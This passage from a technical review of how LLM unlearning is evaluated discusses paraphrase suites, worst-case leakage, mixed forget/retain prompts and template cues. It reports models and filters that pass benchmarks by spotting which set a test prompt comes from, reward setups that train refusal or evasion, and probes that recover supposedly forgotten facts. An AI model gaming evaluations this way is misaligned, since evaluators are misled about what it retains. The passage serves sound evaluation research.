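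On the 10% set, PDU's gap disappears. The paper doesn't isolate the reason, but a larger forget set also means more unlearning steps and more varied questions. A paraphrase result for one forget set doesn't reliably predict the result for another, even with the same method and model.

The first row shows that, before any unlearning, rewording the questions lowered the model's score on the 1% set by 32.5 points, from 82.5% to 50%. Some of that drop is ordinary brittleness in a small model that learned each fact from one question, and some may come from faulty paraphrases like the one with the wrong birthday. PDU's reworded score of 36.7% is alarming only because the model scored 50% on reworded questions before unlearning. Someone who compared it with 82.5% would think the method had worked reasonably well.

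### Testing the metrics themselves

Dorna and colleagues used their OpenUnlearning toolkit to test the faithfulness and robustness of 12 metrics, including ROUGE, the probability of the answer, TOFU's truth ratio and several membership tests. A faithful metric separates models that trained on the target facts from models that didn't. A robust metric gives the same result after someone fine-tunes the model a little or stores its weights at lower precision. Extraction strength scored best overall. It measures how little of the reference answer a tester has to supply before the model completes the rest word for word.

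Extraction strength detects retained knowledge that word overlap misses. Yu and colleagues trained a model to say it didn't know the answers to the forget questions. Its ROUGE-L was only 0.034, which looks like nearly complete forgetting, but it still gave the correct answers a probability of 0.79, and its extraction strength was 0.71. The model had learned to open with a refusal, but a tester who supplied the start of the real answer could get the rest.

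Yet a metric can separate models that know a fact from models that don't and still give a misleading result for an unlearned model. Extraction strength uses the original answer, word for word. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) compared it with a judge and reworded questions on TOFU. Their own method, ATWU, learns which words in a forget answer carry the target fact and concentrates the unlearning there, while a competing method, FUNDIAL, concentrates on nouns. ATWU reduced extraction strength on the forget set from 0.706 to 0.035 and FUNDIAL reduced it to 0.047, a negligible difference. With the judge and the reworded questions, however, the forget score fell by 84% for ATWU and 41% for FUNDIAL.

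Yüce and colleagues chose every method's settings on TOFU by extraction strength, because it takes little compute. That selection favours settings that do well on the original wording, and it may have widened the gap. When developers tune on a metric because it takes little compute, that metric will probably overstate how good the result is, even if it performed well in a general comparison of metrics.

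### The mean and the worst case

Once every response has a score, the evaluator has to turn several scores per fact into one. Let $z_{ij} = 1$ if the model reveals fact $i$ when asked with wording $j$, and 0 otherwise, for $n$ facts and $m$ wordings. The two usual summaries are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} z_{ij}, \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j} z_{ij}$$

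The mean estimates how often a user who picks one of these wordings at random would get the fact. The worst case is the share of facts that at least one wording elicits, which is closer to what a persistent user could recover.

They can differ enormously. Suppose every wording has a 5% chance of producing a leak, independently of the others. With ten wordings, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%$$

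Asking a question in several wordings also raises a retrained model's score. If it guesses right 2% of the time, its chance of at least one correct answer in ten independent attempts is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. Evaluators therefore need to test it on the same ten wordings as the unlearned model. Subtracting that 18% from the unlearned model's 40% gives 22 points of excess leakage. Subtracting the retrained model's single-question rate of 2% would give 38 points, and reporting the 40% with no reference would also greatly overstate the residual knowledge.

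These calculations assume that paraphrases of one question are independent, which they seldom are. Most wordings will elicit a fact the model has kept, and none will elicit one it has lost completely. In the next table, the mean stays at 5% and only the spread of the leaks changes.

| Spread of the leaks | Mean | At least one leak in ten |
|---|---|---|
| No two wordings ever leak the same fact | 5% | 50% |
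| Every wording of every fact has an independent 5% chance | 5% | 40% |
| One fact in ten leaks on half of its wordings | 5% | 10% |
| One fact in twenty leaks on every wording | 5% | 5% |

So evaluators can't work out the worst case from the mean and have to measure it for both models. The retrained model's guesses may be even more strongly correlated. If it guesses that an author with a Japanese name was born in Tokyo, it will probably do so in all ten wordings, and its worst-case score could then stay near 2%.

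The worst-case score, which counts a fact as leaked if any wording elicits it, also rises as the suite grows. If each wording independently has a 5% chance of eliciting a fact, the chance that at least one does is 54% with 15 wordings and 79% with 30. Worst-case scores from suites of different sizes are therefore not comparable, even on the same facts. Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly reports a leak in one response out of 200 would, over 30 prompts, flag about 14% of the facts that the model had forgotten.

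Singh and colleagues used the worst case over about 30 prompts per fact as their main measure. They gave the model each of the 15 paraphrases twice, once alone and once after three retain questions with their answers, which encourage the model to keep answering. On RWKU, where they used nine paraphrases, the worst-case forget score was 6–28% higher than the score from a single question across the unlearning methods. It was also 17% higher for the original model. Part of the increase therefore comes from knowledge that a single question failed to detect even before unlearning, and doesn't reflect a fault in the unlearning.

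On the dataset introduced with JensUn, the original model had a worst-case score of 76%. Negative preference optimisation reduced it to 6%, RMU to 12% and SimNPO to 32%. JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions in the forget set while matching its old behaviour on the retain set, reduced it to 0%. A zero over so many prompts means the judge never wrongly marked a JensUn response as correct, though a refusal is much easier to judge than a wrong date.

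A worst-case score is meaningful only if the answers are hard to guess. TOFU includes yes-or-no questions, and a model that answered ten wordings of one such question at random would be right at least once 99.9% of the time. Singh and colleagues therefore wrote open questions with specific answers.

### Worst case for forgetting, mean for retention

Yüce and colleagues adopted this approach in their 2026 evaluation, measuring forgetting by the worst case and retention by the mean. Singh and colleagues justify the split by the purpose of each test. Data protection law and removal requests require that nobody can recover the information, so a single wording that recovers it is a failure. The retention test should reflect how well the model normally answers. They averaged over the original question and six new paraphrases for each of 100 retain questions not used in the unlearning.

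Scoring forget and retain questions by the same rule would produce odd results. A badly damaged model could look intact if one correct answer out of seven earned full credit on a retain question. If one wrong answer meant failure, even the original model would do badly, since it answered only about 60% of the retain prompts correctly.

The asymmetry has a cost when an evaluator combines the two. Yüce and colleagues define forget quality (FQ) as the percentage fall in the worst-case forget score, and retain degradation (RD) as the percentage fall in the retain score. Unlearning quality is then

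$$\text{UQ} = \max(0,\ \text{FQ} - \text{RD})$$

On TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ATWU had a forget quality (FQ) of 95.2 and an RD of 3.5, which gives an unlearning quality of 95.2 − 3.5 = 91.7. RMU's unlearning quality was 85.9. JensUn had the highest FQ, 98.0, and an unlearning quality of 88.3. Subtracting RD from FQ is a convention, because a point of FQ isn't equivalent to a point of RD. FQ is based on the most revealing of many responses and RD on an average response, so a longer suite would change FQ more than RD.

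The combined score also misses some kinds of damage. When another model compared the JensUn model's responses to ordinary instructions with the original model's, JensUn won only 11% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. In Singh and colleagues' own experiment on historical facts, it won 48%. The two groups used different models and data, and the difference shows that a good result on one forget set does not guarantee a good result on another.

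For a deletion claim, the right target is the retrained model's FQ, which would probably be below 100 because of lucky guesses.

### Asking the same question again

A user can also repeat a question without changing a word. If the system samples its responses, each attempt is another chance of a leak, and the arithmetic is the same as for paraphrases. Reisizadeh and colleagues' leak@k, mentioned earlier, is a worst case over $k$ sampled responses $y_1, \dots, y_k$ to one prompt:

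$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S(y_j)\Big]$$

Here $S$ scores how much a response reveals. The evaluator can use ROUGE, a judge's verdict or any other score, and the faults of that score also affect leak@k.

If $S$ is simply 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, an evaluator can draw a larger number of responses, $n$, count the leaks, $c$, and estimate

$$\text{leak@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

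The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ responses in which none leaks. If 2 of 200 responses leak, leak@1 is 1% and leak@64 is about 54%. Greedy decoding, which always gives the same response, might show no leak.

Reisizadeh and colleagues found on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP that models that appeared to have forgotten under greedy decoding revealed the target again under ordinary sampling. Almost every method they tried had this problem. They proposed RULE, short for Robust Unlearning under the LEak@k metric, and reported that on TOFU it produced a model with no leaks over a large number of samples. They present it as a first step. Finding no leaks over many samples is a stronger result than finding none under greedy decoding, but sampling one prompt many times tests only that wording, so it doesn't replace testing paraphrases.

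Sampling ten wordings 64 times each produces 640 responses per fact. If each response independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the fact, the chance of at least one leak is 47%. More attempts also produce more correct guesses, as the bus number example showed, so the retrained model needs the same number of attempts.

### What a suite can miss

The instruction to the generator determines what the suite contains. Singh and colleagues asked for grammatically correct questions with the same meaning, and Choi and colleagues asked for the same type of question each time. Neither suite will contain a misspelt fragment, a statement for the model to confirm, or a follow-up to an earlier answer, though people type all of these. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only single questions in English. More paraphrases from the same generator make the estimate more precise for that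 kind of wording, but not for other kinds. In the photograph experiment described earlier, for example, only the yes-or-no questions exposed the leaks.

Paraphrases that drift in meaning affect the mean and the worst case differently. A rewording that no longer asks for the fact, like the one with the wrong birthday, lowers the mean and makes the model look safer, but it has little effect on the worst case if other wordings are sound. A rewording that gives a hint barely moves the mean if it is one of ten, but it can decide the worst case by itself. Evaluators who use the worst case should therefore read the prompts that produced leaks, beginning with the facts for which only one wording succeeded. If a retrained model leaks on the same wording, that is good evidence that the prompt caused the leak.

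A suite also loses value once developers can train on it. Training on paraphrases is a legitimate way to make unlearning more general, and Singh and colleagues did it with a separate set. But if the test questions themselves enter the unlearning data, a low score shows only that the model suppresses those sentences, which is the weakness the suite was meant to expose. Evaluators can publish the generation rules and keep some questions private, or write a fresh batch with a new generator for each evaluation. If a model does much better on the published questions than on fresh ones of similar difficulty, its unlearning was probably fitted to the published questions.

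## Prompts that mix forget and retain content

Even in a large paraphrase suite, each prompt asks about one fact, which the model should either forget or keep. A model can therefore pass both forget and retain tests by refusing every prompt it classifies as forget content and answering all others as it did before unlearning. This strategy fails on a mixed prompt, because neither refusing nor answering the whole prompt is correct.

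Suppose such a model sorts every ordinary test question correctly, and that before unlearning it knew 95% of the facts in both sets. It scores 0% on the forget prompts and 95% on the retain prompts, which looks almost perfect. Now give it prompts with one question of each kind. Let $p$ be the chance that it labels such a prompt "forget", and let $a_F$ and $a_R$ be the original model's accuracy on the forget and retain questions. The sorter answers the forget half correctly at rate $(1-p)a_F$ and the retain half at rate $(1-p)a_R$, so the gap between them is

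$$(1-p)(a_R - a_F)$$

When both accuracies are 95%, the gap is zero for every value of $p$. Making the sorter stricter reduces correct answers to the forget half and the retain half by the same amount. A model that had lost only the target knowledge would still answer about 95% of the retain halves and few of the forget halves.

### Two authors in one prompt

Thaker and colleagues built mixed prompts by joining two TOFU questions in a numbered list. In their example, the first question asks which author was born in Astana, Kazakhstan, on 7 February 1952. The answer, Nikolai Abilov, is in the forget set. The second asks for the full name of the author born in Accra, Ghana, on 17 July 1953. The answer, Adwoa Ampomah, is in the retain set.

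The retrained model named Ampomah correctly. For the first question it gave no name, only the incorrect claim that the author was known for historical fiction. A model with refusal training replied to the whole prompt with a one-sentence refusal. ECO, which trains a classifier to recognise forget prompts and then corrupts their embeddings, did not corrupt this prompt's embeddings, and the model named both authors.

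ECO's response in this example isn't typical. When Thaker and colleagues ran the test on the 10% forget set, both ECO and refusal training tended to treat the whole prompt as a forget prompt and refuse. Both methods scored high on the retain question alone and much lower when it was paired with a forget question. Gradient ascent scored about the same in both settings, though it scored lower than the other two on the retain question alone. It made only one pass over the forget set instead of TOFU's usual five, so the model may not have changed enough to show the problem. The experiment scored only the retain half, so it doesn't measure how often the forget half leaked.

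### A forgotten term among the wrong answers

Forget content can disrupt a response even when the prompt doesn't ask about it. Thaker and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B before and after unlearning with RMU. They took MMLU questions, which the model should still answer, and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in WMDP's forget data.

| | Fall before unlearning | Fall after RMU |
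|---|---|---|
| College biology | 2% | 20% |
| All of MMLU | 12% | 27% |

These figures are probably percentage points. Zephyr originally scored 58.1% on MMLU, and RMU left it close to that. A fall of 27 points would take the score to about 30%, which fits Thaker and colleagues' description of the result as near-random. A relative fall of 27% would leave the score at about 42%.

The unlearned model's score fell 15 points more than the original model's across MMLU and 18 points more in college biology. A version of RMU with latent adversarial training, a technique for making models more robust, did even worse and scored below chance in every category.

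Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), including five of that study's six authors, repeated the test in a benchmark called BLUR, which is unrelated to the unlearning method of the same name. They drew each replacement at random from a list of terms common in the forget data, instead of using one term throughout. RMU's accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the scores they report for gradient ascent and NPO changed by less than two points.

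BLUR gives no score for the original model on the swapped questions, so the swap itself might explain RMU's 11-point fall. Thaker and colleagues saw a fall of about that size in the original model. The models trained with the other methods started from the same Zephyr model, and their scores barely changed, which suggests that BLUR's swap does little harm by itself. But those models aren't a neutral control. Hu and colleagues suggest that gradient-based training makes the inserted terms less probable, which may make the swapped option easier for them to reject.

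Results on the other benchmarks show why the starting score matters. Accuracy rose by roughly four to five points after the swap for models unlearned on TOFU, perhaps because an out-of-place option is easy to rule out. Accuracy hardly changed for gradient ascent and NPO on Harry Potter, but it was close to chance before the swap, at 26–28%, and could not fall much further.

RMU's weakness may arise because a single familiar term can set off the scrambling of activations that RMU trains into the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes work by Dang and colleagues, who compare such terms to hidden triggers that an attacker might plant in a model. They found that adding random noise during the retain part of training greatly reduced the damage without weakening forgetting. Peleg and colleagues' question about the letters in "Challenger" exposed the same kind of failure.

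### BLUR's mixed prompts

Most of BLUR's mixed prompts follow the TOFU design, with a forget question first and a retain question second. Hu and colleagues wrote or adapted questions for four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Forget half | Retain half |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | 400 questions from the 10% forget set | Questions about the other invented authors |
| Who's Harry Potter | 200 new questions about the books | 1,000 questions about ten other fiction series |
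| WMDP | Biology and chemistry items, rewritten without options | 713 questions on seven college subjects |
| RWKU | 1,702 questions about famous people | Questions on unrelated subjects, such as car brands |

ROUGE-L recall measures how well each unlearned model preserved the original model's answer to the retain question. The table compares the retain question asked alone with the same kind of question in a mixed prompt.

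| Benchmark | Gradient ascent, alone | Gradient ascent, mixed | NPO, alone | NPO, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.311 | 0.142 | 0.302 | 0.151 |
| WMDP | 0.234 | 0.056 | 0.188 | 0.057 |
| RWKU | 0.249 | 0.092 | 0.191 | 0.053 |
| TOFU | 0.323 | 0.308 | 0.523 | 0.299 |

Every score in the table fell by at least 40%, except the score for gradient ascent on TOFU. Hu and colleagues conclude that the forget content in the prompt harms the model's answers about retained knowledge. The scores don't establish this, because a mixed prompt not only contains forget content but also combines two questions. A model may shorten, rephrase or skip its answer to the second question, whatever the first is about.

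The obvious check is to give the original model the same mixed prompts, but BLUR reports no ROUGE score for this in its main results or appendix. The original model would score 1 on a retain question asked alone, because the reference is its own answer. It would almost certainly score lower on a mixed prompt.

One of BLUR's examples shows how much lower it could be. When asked only about Euler's theorem, the original Zephyr model explained what happens when you raise a number to the power $p-1$ for a prime $p$. When the same question followed one about norovirus, Zephyr began with a number that is the product of distinct primes. The two answers share few words, so the second would have scored badly against the first even though Zephyr had not unlearned anything.

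BLUR reports the original model's perplexity, a measure of how predictable a response's wording is, on mixed prompts. On Harry Potter, perplexity was nearly the same for retain questions alone (1.53) and mixed prompts (1.54), while on WMDP it rose from 1.38 to 2.12. A response can have low perplexity and still omit the second answer.

The forget content probably causes some of the fall. In BLUR's example from a model unlearned on WMDP, the response to the Euler question alone was full of stray symbols but still recognisable, while the response to the mixed prompt contained nothing useful about the theorem. But nobody can tell from BLUR's scores how much of the average fall the forget content caused.

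### Two retain questions as a control

Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, ran a version of the missing check. They tested TOFU models on pairs of forget (F) and retain (R) questions in four arrangements: RR, RF, FR and FF. An RR prompt contains two questions but no forget content, so comparing it with FR separates the two possible causes.

The results depended on the type of method. Gradient ascent, NPO and entropy maximisation (which trains the model towards equal probabilities for every possible next token) don't teach a particular replacement answer. With these methods, the model answered retain questions worse when they were paired with a forget question than with another retain question, so the forget content caused damage. The retain questions paired with a forget question scored about as low as forget questions asked alone.

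Refusal training failed even on RR prompts. The models often refused the second retain question and scored lower on it than on a forget question asked alone. They also answered the first question of an FF prompt more often than a single forget question. Jeung and colleagues attribute this to training on single questions, which taught the model to give either one answer or one refusal. The refusal of both TOFU questions in Thaker and colleagues' example may therefore have had as much to do with the two-question format as with Abilov.

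A fuller test would put the RR and FR prompts to the original model as well. Let $s_M(RR)$ and $s_M(FR)$ be model $M$'s score on the second question in each arrangement, with $U$ for the unlearned model and $B$ for the original one. The damage due to unlearning and forget content together is

$$\big[s_U(RR) - s_U(FR)\big] - \big[s_B(RR) - s_B(FR)\big]$$

In an invented example, the unlearned model answers 80% of retain questions correctly when they stand alone, 60% when they follow another retain question (RR) and 35% when they follow a forget question (FR). BLUR's comparison would show the 45-point fall from 80% to 35%. If the original model does equally well on RR and FR prompts, 20 of those points come from asking two questions and 25 from the forget content. To support a deletion claim, the retrained model should be used instead of the original.

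### Training on mixed prompts

Jeung and colleagues also defined a separability score, which subtracts the forget score from the retain score on mixed prompts:

$$\text{SEPS} = \max(\text{retain score} - \text{forget score},\ 0)$$

Both scores are averages over the RF and FR orders. A model that only sorts whole prompts scores about zero, as the earlier calculation implies. The table shows results on the 1% forget set, and higher is better in every column. "Answer preservation" is an extra training term that keeps the original answers more probable than refusals on retain questions.

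| Method | Retain questions alone | Forgetting, questions alone | SEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Entropy maximisation | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Refusal training | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Refusal with answer preservation | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Refusal training on mixed prompts | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Entropy maximisation looks best in the first two columns, but its separability is almost zero. An evaluator who used only separate tests would probably have chosen it.

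The last row is Jeung and colleagues' own method, which trains the model on mixed prompts in both orders to refuse the forget question and answer the retain question normally. This training made the model better at separating the two questions, though the improvement was smaller on the 10% set, where SEPS was 0.26. On single forget questions, however, the model revealed far more of the target information than refusal with answer preservation did. A judge rating how much of that information appeared, from 0 to 1, gave the two methods 0.40 and 0.05 respectively.

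### A method from 2026

Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, take a different approach with their method, EASE. It leaves the original model unchanged and corrects its logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. Two small assistant models supply the correction. The deletion assistant learns the forget set and the retain examples most similar to it, while the compensation assistant learns only those similar retain examples. For each possible token $v$,

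$$\ell_{\text{EASE}}(v) = \ell_{\text{original}}(v) - \beta^-\,\ell_{\text{deletion}}(v) + \beta^+\,\ell_{\text{compensation}}(v)$$

where $\beta^-$ and $\beta^+$ set the strength of each correction. Because the correction changes from token to token, it can in principle suppress one half of a response and leave the other intact. The assistants train on ordinary single questions, so a good result on mixed prompts wouldn't come from practice with the format.

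The test used 232 mixed prompts and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A language model wrote the prompts to resemble real requests, such as help with a fact sheet about two authors. All the prompts concern the same two forgotten authors, because TOFU's 1% forget set has no others. Unlike BLUR, this test includes both the original and the retrained model. The table shows each response's word overlap with the retain answer and with the forget answer. The targeting score is the retain overlap multiplied by one minus the forget overlap.

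| Model | Retain overlap | Forget overlap | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.255 | 0.374 | 0.155 |
| Retrained | 0.246 | 0.282 | 0.172 |
| NPO | 0.165 | 0.310 | 0.111 |
| SimNPO | 0.251 | 0.365 | 0.155 |
| ULD | 0.249 | 0.315 | 0.185 |
| EASE | 0.259 | 0.245 | 0.190 |

The original model's retain overlap is only 0.255, although it trained on these facts. Without that row, a reader might think SimNPO's 0.251 shows severe damage, when it is almost the same as before unlearning. NPO did lose retained knowledge. In one example, it refused the question about the forgotten author and never got to the question about the retained author.

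Cong and colleagues emphasise that EASE's forget overlap is 22% lower than that of ULD, an earlier method that also corrects logits with an assistant model. This favours EASE if the claim is suppression, but the two methods are about equally good if the claim is deletion, because ULD's overlap is 0.033 above the retrained model's and EASE's is 0.037 below it. The targeting score does not show this, since both methods score higher than the retrained model. The original and retrained models also differ by only 0.017 on that score, so EASE's lead of 0.005 over ULD is weak evidence that EASE is better.

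### Prompts that belong to neither class

Some prompts can't be split into a forget half and a retain half. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraine. Botox is botulinum toxin, a potential biological weapon, but the question is an ordinary medical one. They don't score any model's response to it.

A model retrained without a set of papers on weaponising toxins could still have learned about Botox from medical texts, so for a deletion claim, the unlearned model should be able to answer questions about Botox. For a suppression claim, the developer has to decide whether the policy covers medical uses of a dangerous substance. In both cases, an evaluator can't determine the correct behaviour just by checking whether the word "botulinum" belongs to the forget set or the retain set.

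Cong and colleagues prove a simple limit on how well blanket suppression can match a retrained model. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the retrained model gives one of the answers a method suppresses, and let $\alpha$ be the probability that the unlearned model still gives one of them. If $\alpha$ is below $\rho$, then

$$\text{distance between the two models} \ge \rho - \alpha$$

The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any set of answers. The suppressed answers are one such set, and the probabilities differ by $\rho - \alpha$ on it, so the distance is at least that large. If a retrained model would answer the Botox question usefully 90% of the time and the unlearned model does so 5% of the time, the distance is at least 0.85. Better training can't bring it below 0.85 while the method still suppresses those answers.

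BLUR's appendix does include a test with prompts that are hard to split into forget and retain parts. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions linking Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power. Hu and colleagues put these questions to models that had unlearned Harry Potter. Another language model gave each response two ratings from 1 to 5, one for how little it revealed about Harry Potter and one for how much correct information it gave about *The Lord of the Rings*. Most responses revealed little about Harry Potter, but in more than 80% of cases the rating for *The Lord of the Rings* was below 3.

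This result lacks the same control, since Hu and colleagues give no average rating for the original model. The original model's answer about the One Ring describes the ring as "not a physical object", so some of the low ratings may reflect the 7-billion-parameter model's limited knowledge before unlearning. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the desired response to such a question is unclear.

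### Whether better benchmarks help

Thaker and colleagues doubt that adding harder prompts to benchmarks will solve the problem. They predict what they call a cat-and-mouse game, in which researchers find a weakness, benchmark designers patch it, and developers build methods that pass the new test but fail on some other change to the prompts. They would prefer formal definitions, clear threat models and efficient methods with provable guarantees, though they also recommend that benchmarks include several question formats and keep some hidden from developers.

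Jeung and colleagues' method trains on mixed prompts, written as numbered pairs in the same layout as their main test, so part of its success may come from familiarity with that layout. In a harder test, with up to eight questions per prompt and a different template, their models still separated forget questions from retain questions better than the alternatives did. The benefit therefore extends beyond pairs, but all 180 prompts in the harder test were still lists of TOFU questions.

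Hu and colleagues accept that no set of prompts can guarantee unlearning, but they defend benchmarks as a way to catch common failures. Mixed prompts are useful for this because a model that only sorts whole prompts into forget and retain can pass separate tests for each but can't score well on a mixed set. Where a retrained model exists, the correct behaviour on mixed prompts is also clear, which isn't true of every change an evaluator might make to a prompt.

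A developer could still pass BLUR's main test with a slightly better sorter that splits the prompt at the number 2 and labels each question separately. That sorter would fail on questions that compare a forgotten subject with a retained one, but the Harry Potter versions have no retrained model to use as a reference for correct responses. TOFU could provide one with little effort. An evaluator could ask what two invented authors have in common, one from the forget set and one from the retain set, and compare the unlearned model's response with the retrained model's. Cong and colleagues' instructions for writing mixed prompts ruled out such plain comparison questions.

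## Test prompts that reveal which set they come from

Benchmark prompts often contain a cue, such as a full name, a topic word or a fixed opening sentence, that lets a model distinguish the forget set from the retain set. If the model reacts to that cue by refusing or writing nonsense, most metrics give the response a low score. The evaluator then concludes that the knowledge is gone, when the model may only have recognised the prompt.

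A model that outputs nonsense can score as well as one that refuses to answer. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* describes a model that, after gradient ascent on TOFU, answered with lists of random words, such as "always" repeated over and over. Its scores for remembered content were close to zero, so it appeared to have forgotten very well. A retrained model would more likely have written a fluent wrong answer.

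### A list of names that passes TOFU

Each question-and-answer pair in TOFU is about one invented author, and almost every pair contains that author's full name. Thaker and colleagues used this to write a filter that involves no machine learning. It searches the user's question and the model's response for the name of any forgotten author and, if it finds one, replaces the response with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that."

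Without changing the model's weights, the filter withheld every answer in the 1% and 5% forget sets and 99.7% of those in the 10% set, where it missed one pair that gave only a surname. It scored 100% on the retain questions. It also didn't affect the questions about real authors and world facts, because they never mention TOFU's invented authors.

This filter wouldn't pass TOFU's own forget-quality test. With the filter in place, an answer that contains a forgotten name has zero probability, which leaves the truth ratio undefined. A retrained model also wouldn't give the same refusal every time. The filter succeeds only where the evaluator counts missing answers, as some later papers using TOFU do. It would also miss a question about what the father of "the author born in Taipei" on a certain date did for a living, if the model replies with the job alone.

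### The word "college" in WMDP

*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ECO. A small separate language model estimates the probability that a prompt concerns the target. If the probability exceeds a threshold, ECO alters one number in each token's embedding and passes the corrupted prompt to the original model, whose weights are unchanged. Liu and colleagues tune the strength of the corruption so that scores on forget prompts come close to those expected of a retrained model. If the classifier misses a prompt about the target, the model answers it as it would have without ECO.

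For WMDP, the first version of ECO trained its classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of on the documents supplied for unlearning. Thaker and colleagues found that the classifier relied on a sentence the test software puts before each question to introduce multiple-choice questions on some topic. For the MMLU questions in the retain set, the topic was generally something like "college biology", while the WMDP topics never included the word "college". The classifier separated the two sets perfectly with this sentence in place, but its accuracy fell to 37% without it, worse than random guessing.

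That 37% is the classifier's accuracy, not the model's score on WMDP. But ECO can only suppress what its classifier flags, so a good WMDP score with the sentence in place is weak evidence of how well ECO works for users, who don't introduce their questions that way.

In a later version of the paper, Liu and colleagues train the WMDP classifier on synthetic questions and keep the real ones for evaluation. This answers the objection about training on the test, although a classifier could still pick up a cue from the template. For TOFU, they train the classifier on the whole forget set, arguing that the set fully captures the target and the classifier needn't generalise beyond it. TOFU's forget prompts are those same questions, so a good score there shows that the classifier recognises its own training data.

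### The form of a question as a cue

Unlearning that changes the weights can also depend on a template. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied the TOFU questions that ask for an author's full name in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. Most of these questions start with similar words, as do their answers ("The full name of the fictitious author born in..."). Gradient ascent made this stock phrasing improbable faster than it did the names.

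Yoon, Hong and colleagues tested whether the unlearned model still retained the names by giving it the question and the opening of the answer, up to the word "is". The model then supplied the forgotten name about 90% of the time. The test probably had only ten questions, one for each forgotten author, but nobody could guess "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" in full from a place and date of birth.

Varying the questions before unlearning largely solved this problem. When GPT-4o had rewritten each question in a different form, supplying the opening recovered 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none later. The model also forgot in fewer steps and kept more of its other knowledge, with an average retain score of 0.31 instead of 0.16. Once both models had stopped answering the ordinary question, they would have scored the same on a test made of such questions.

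### Training on the test questions

Some developers test unlearning on the same prompts they used for training. PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset that researchers also use for unlearning, has a separate test set, but Thaker and colleagues found two papers that claimed success after testing only on the training prompts.

Thaker and colleagues also built their own classifier for WMDP to test how well the approach works on new questions. It adds a linear layer to Llama-2-7B. When trained on WMDP's documents, it did no better than chance on the questions, probably because research articles look unlike multiple-choice items. They then trained it on half of the WMDP and MMLU questions and tested it on the other half. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first two rows use all the questions, and the last row uses only the held-out half.

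| | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP chemistry | MMLU, all | MMLU virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 52.4 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 25.9 |
| Classifier, held-out questions | 31.7 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 54.1 | 49.4 |

On biology, putting a prompt classifier in front of an unchanged model came within half a point of RMU's score and lowered virology scores far less. If blocked questions score 25%, the rate expected from guessing, the classifier must have blocked about 83% of the biology questions, 53% of the chemistry questions and only 22% of the cybersecurity questions. So the biology part of WMDP is the easiest to pass by classifying prompts alone.

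Holding out questions prevents a classifier from memorising them, but the training and test halves still share a layout, and a cue like "college" would work equally well in both. The classifier seems to have been less reliable on other kinds of prompt. The score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 7.33 to 6.45 out of 10, presumably because the classifier blocked harmless requests that didn't resemble the MMLU questions it had learned to let through.

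### Four rewards and one benchmark score

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to evade without anyone intending it. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to make models forget ten famous people from RWKU, among them Karl Marx, Bruce Lee and Serena Williams. For each training prompt, the model writes eight answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better answers in the group more likely. Balbastre and colleagues compared four rewards:

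- The word-list reward gives 1 to an answer that contains no forbidden term about the person, and 0 to any other.
- The anti-refusal reward uses the same list but pays more if a classifier judges that the answer isn't a refusal.
- The rubric reward asks another language model to judge the answer, and pays in full only for useful information on the broader topic that reveals nothing about the person.
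- The refusal reward pays for whatever the classifier considers a refusal.

Balbastre and colleagues tried each reward on four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Half of the 320 runs started from the original model and half from a model briefly trained on broad-topic answers, because GRPO can reinforce only behaviour a model already shows occasionally. After training, they used RWKU's own tests and also asked the model 60 held-out questions about each person. A different language model labelled the answers to those questions and could give an answer several labels. The original models had revealed information about the person in nearly every answer.

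The table shows the median over the ten people for the 3-billion-parameter model with the extra round of training.

| Reward | Change in RWKU forget score | Reveals the target | Refuses or avoids the topic | Useful on the broader topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | −0.316 | 32.5% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| Anti-refusal | −0.217 | 45.0% | 32.5% | 95.0% |
| Rubric | −0.218 | 1.7% | 82.5% | 98.3% |
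| Refusal | −0.261 | 0.0% | 100% | 6.7% |

The anti-refusal and rubric rewards score almost the same on RWKU, although the anti-refusal model leaked on 45% of the held-out questions and the rubric model on 1.7%. The word-list reward has the best forget score, but its model still leaked on a third of those questions. The refusal reward comes second on RWKU with a model that refused or avoided every question. The rubric model's 82.5% under the same label doesn't indicate the same behaviour, because the label also covers changing the subject, which the rubric rewards. Results varied widely around these medians. For the anti-refusal reward, the middle half of the ten people ranged from 18% to 72% leakage, with a single run for each person.

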